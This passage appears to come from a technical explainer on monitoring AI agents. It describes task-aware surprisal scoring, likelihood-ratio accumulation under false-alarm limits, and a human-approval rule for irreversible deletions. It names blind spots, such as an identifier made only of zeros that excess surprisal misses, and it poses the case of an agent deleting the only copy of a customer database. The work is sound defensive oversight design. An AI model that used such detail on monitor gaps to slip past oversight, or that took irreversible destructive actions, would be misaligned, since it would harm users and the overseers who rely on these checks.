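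A change of task has the same effect. If a user asks the agent to clean up old files, it may rightly delete something in one step out of ten. A monitor that is not given the request will raise an alarm after about 19 steps. It has correctly detected that the agent's behaviour changed, but the user asked for the change. Longer observation only strengthens the false alarm, so the monitor has to take the task into account before it starts accumulating evidence.

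### An order of operations

A monitor can combine these methods in the following order:

1. Split each record into fields, and decide which ones to score and which ones to use only for prediction. Once the monitor has added all the surprisals together, it cannot recover this distinction from the total.
2. Predict the scored fields from the task, the format and the earlier steps. Repeated runs of each task show how much variety to expect.
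3. Subtract the expected surprisal from each scored field. On normal runs kept out of training, the average excess should be close to zero for every task.
4. Compare the fields with references for the deviations that matter, such as repeated identifiers or frequent deletions. Excess surprisal would miss an identifier made only of zeros.
5. Accumulate the likelihood ratios over the steps of a task, and divide the permitted rate of false alarms among the tests. Two tests that share a limit of one in 1,000 equally need 10.97 bits each.
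6. Judge harm separately.

A monitor needs to judge harm separately because probability does not measure it. In the running example, a deletion has a surprisal of 9.97 bits whether the agent removes a temporary file or the only copy of a customer database. If the first deletion would remove the database, the monitor cannot wait for a second. A simple rule could require a person's approval before any deletion that nobody can undo. Deletions make up one in 1,000 normal steps, so the rule would interrupt the agent's normal work at most that often. It would apply even to the first harmful deletion.
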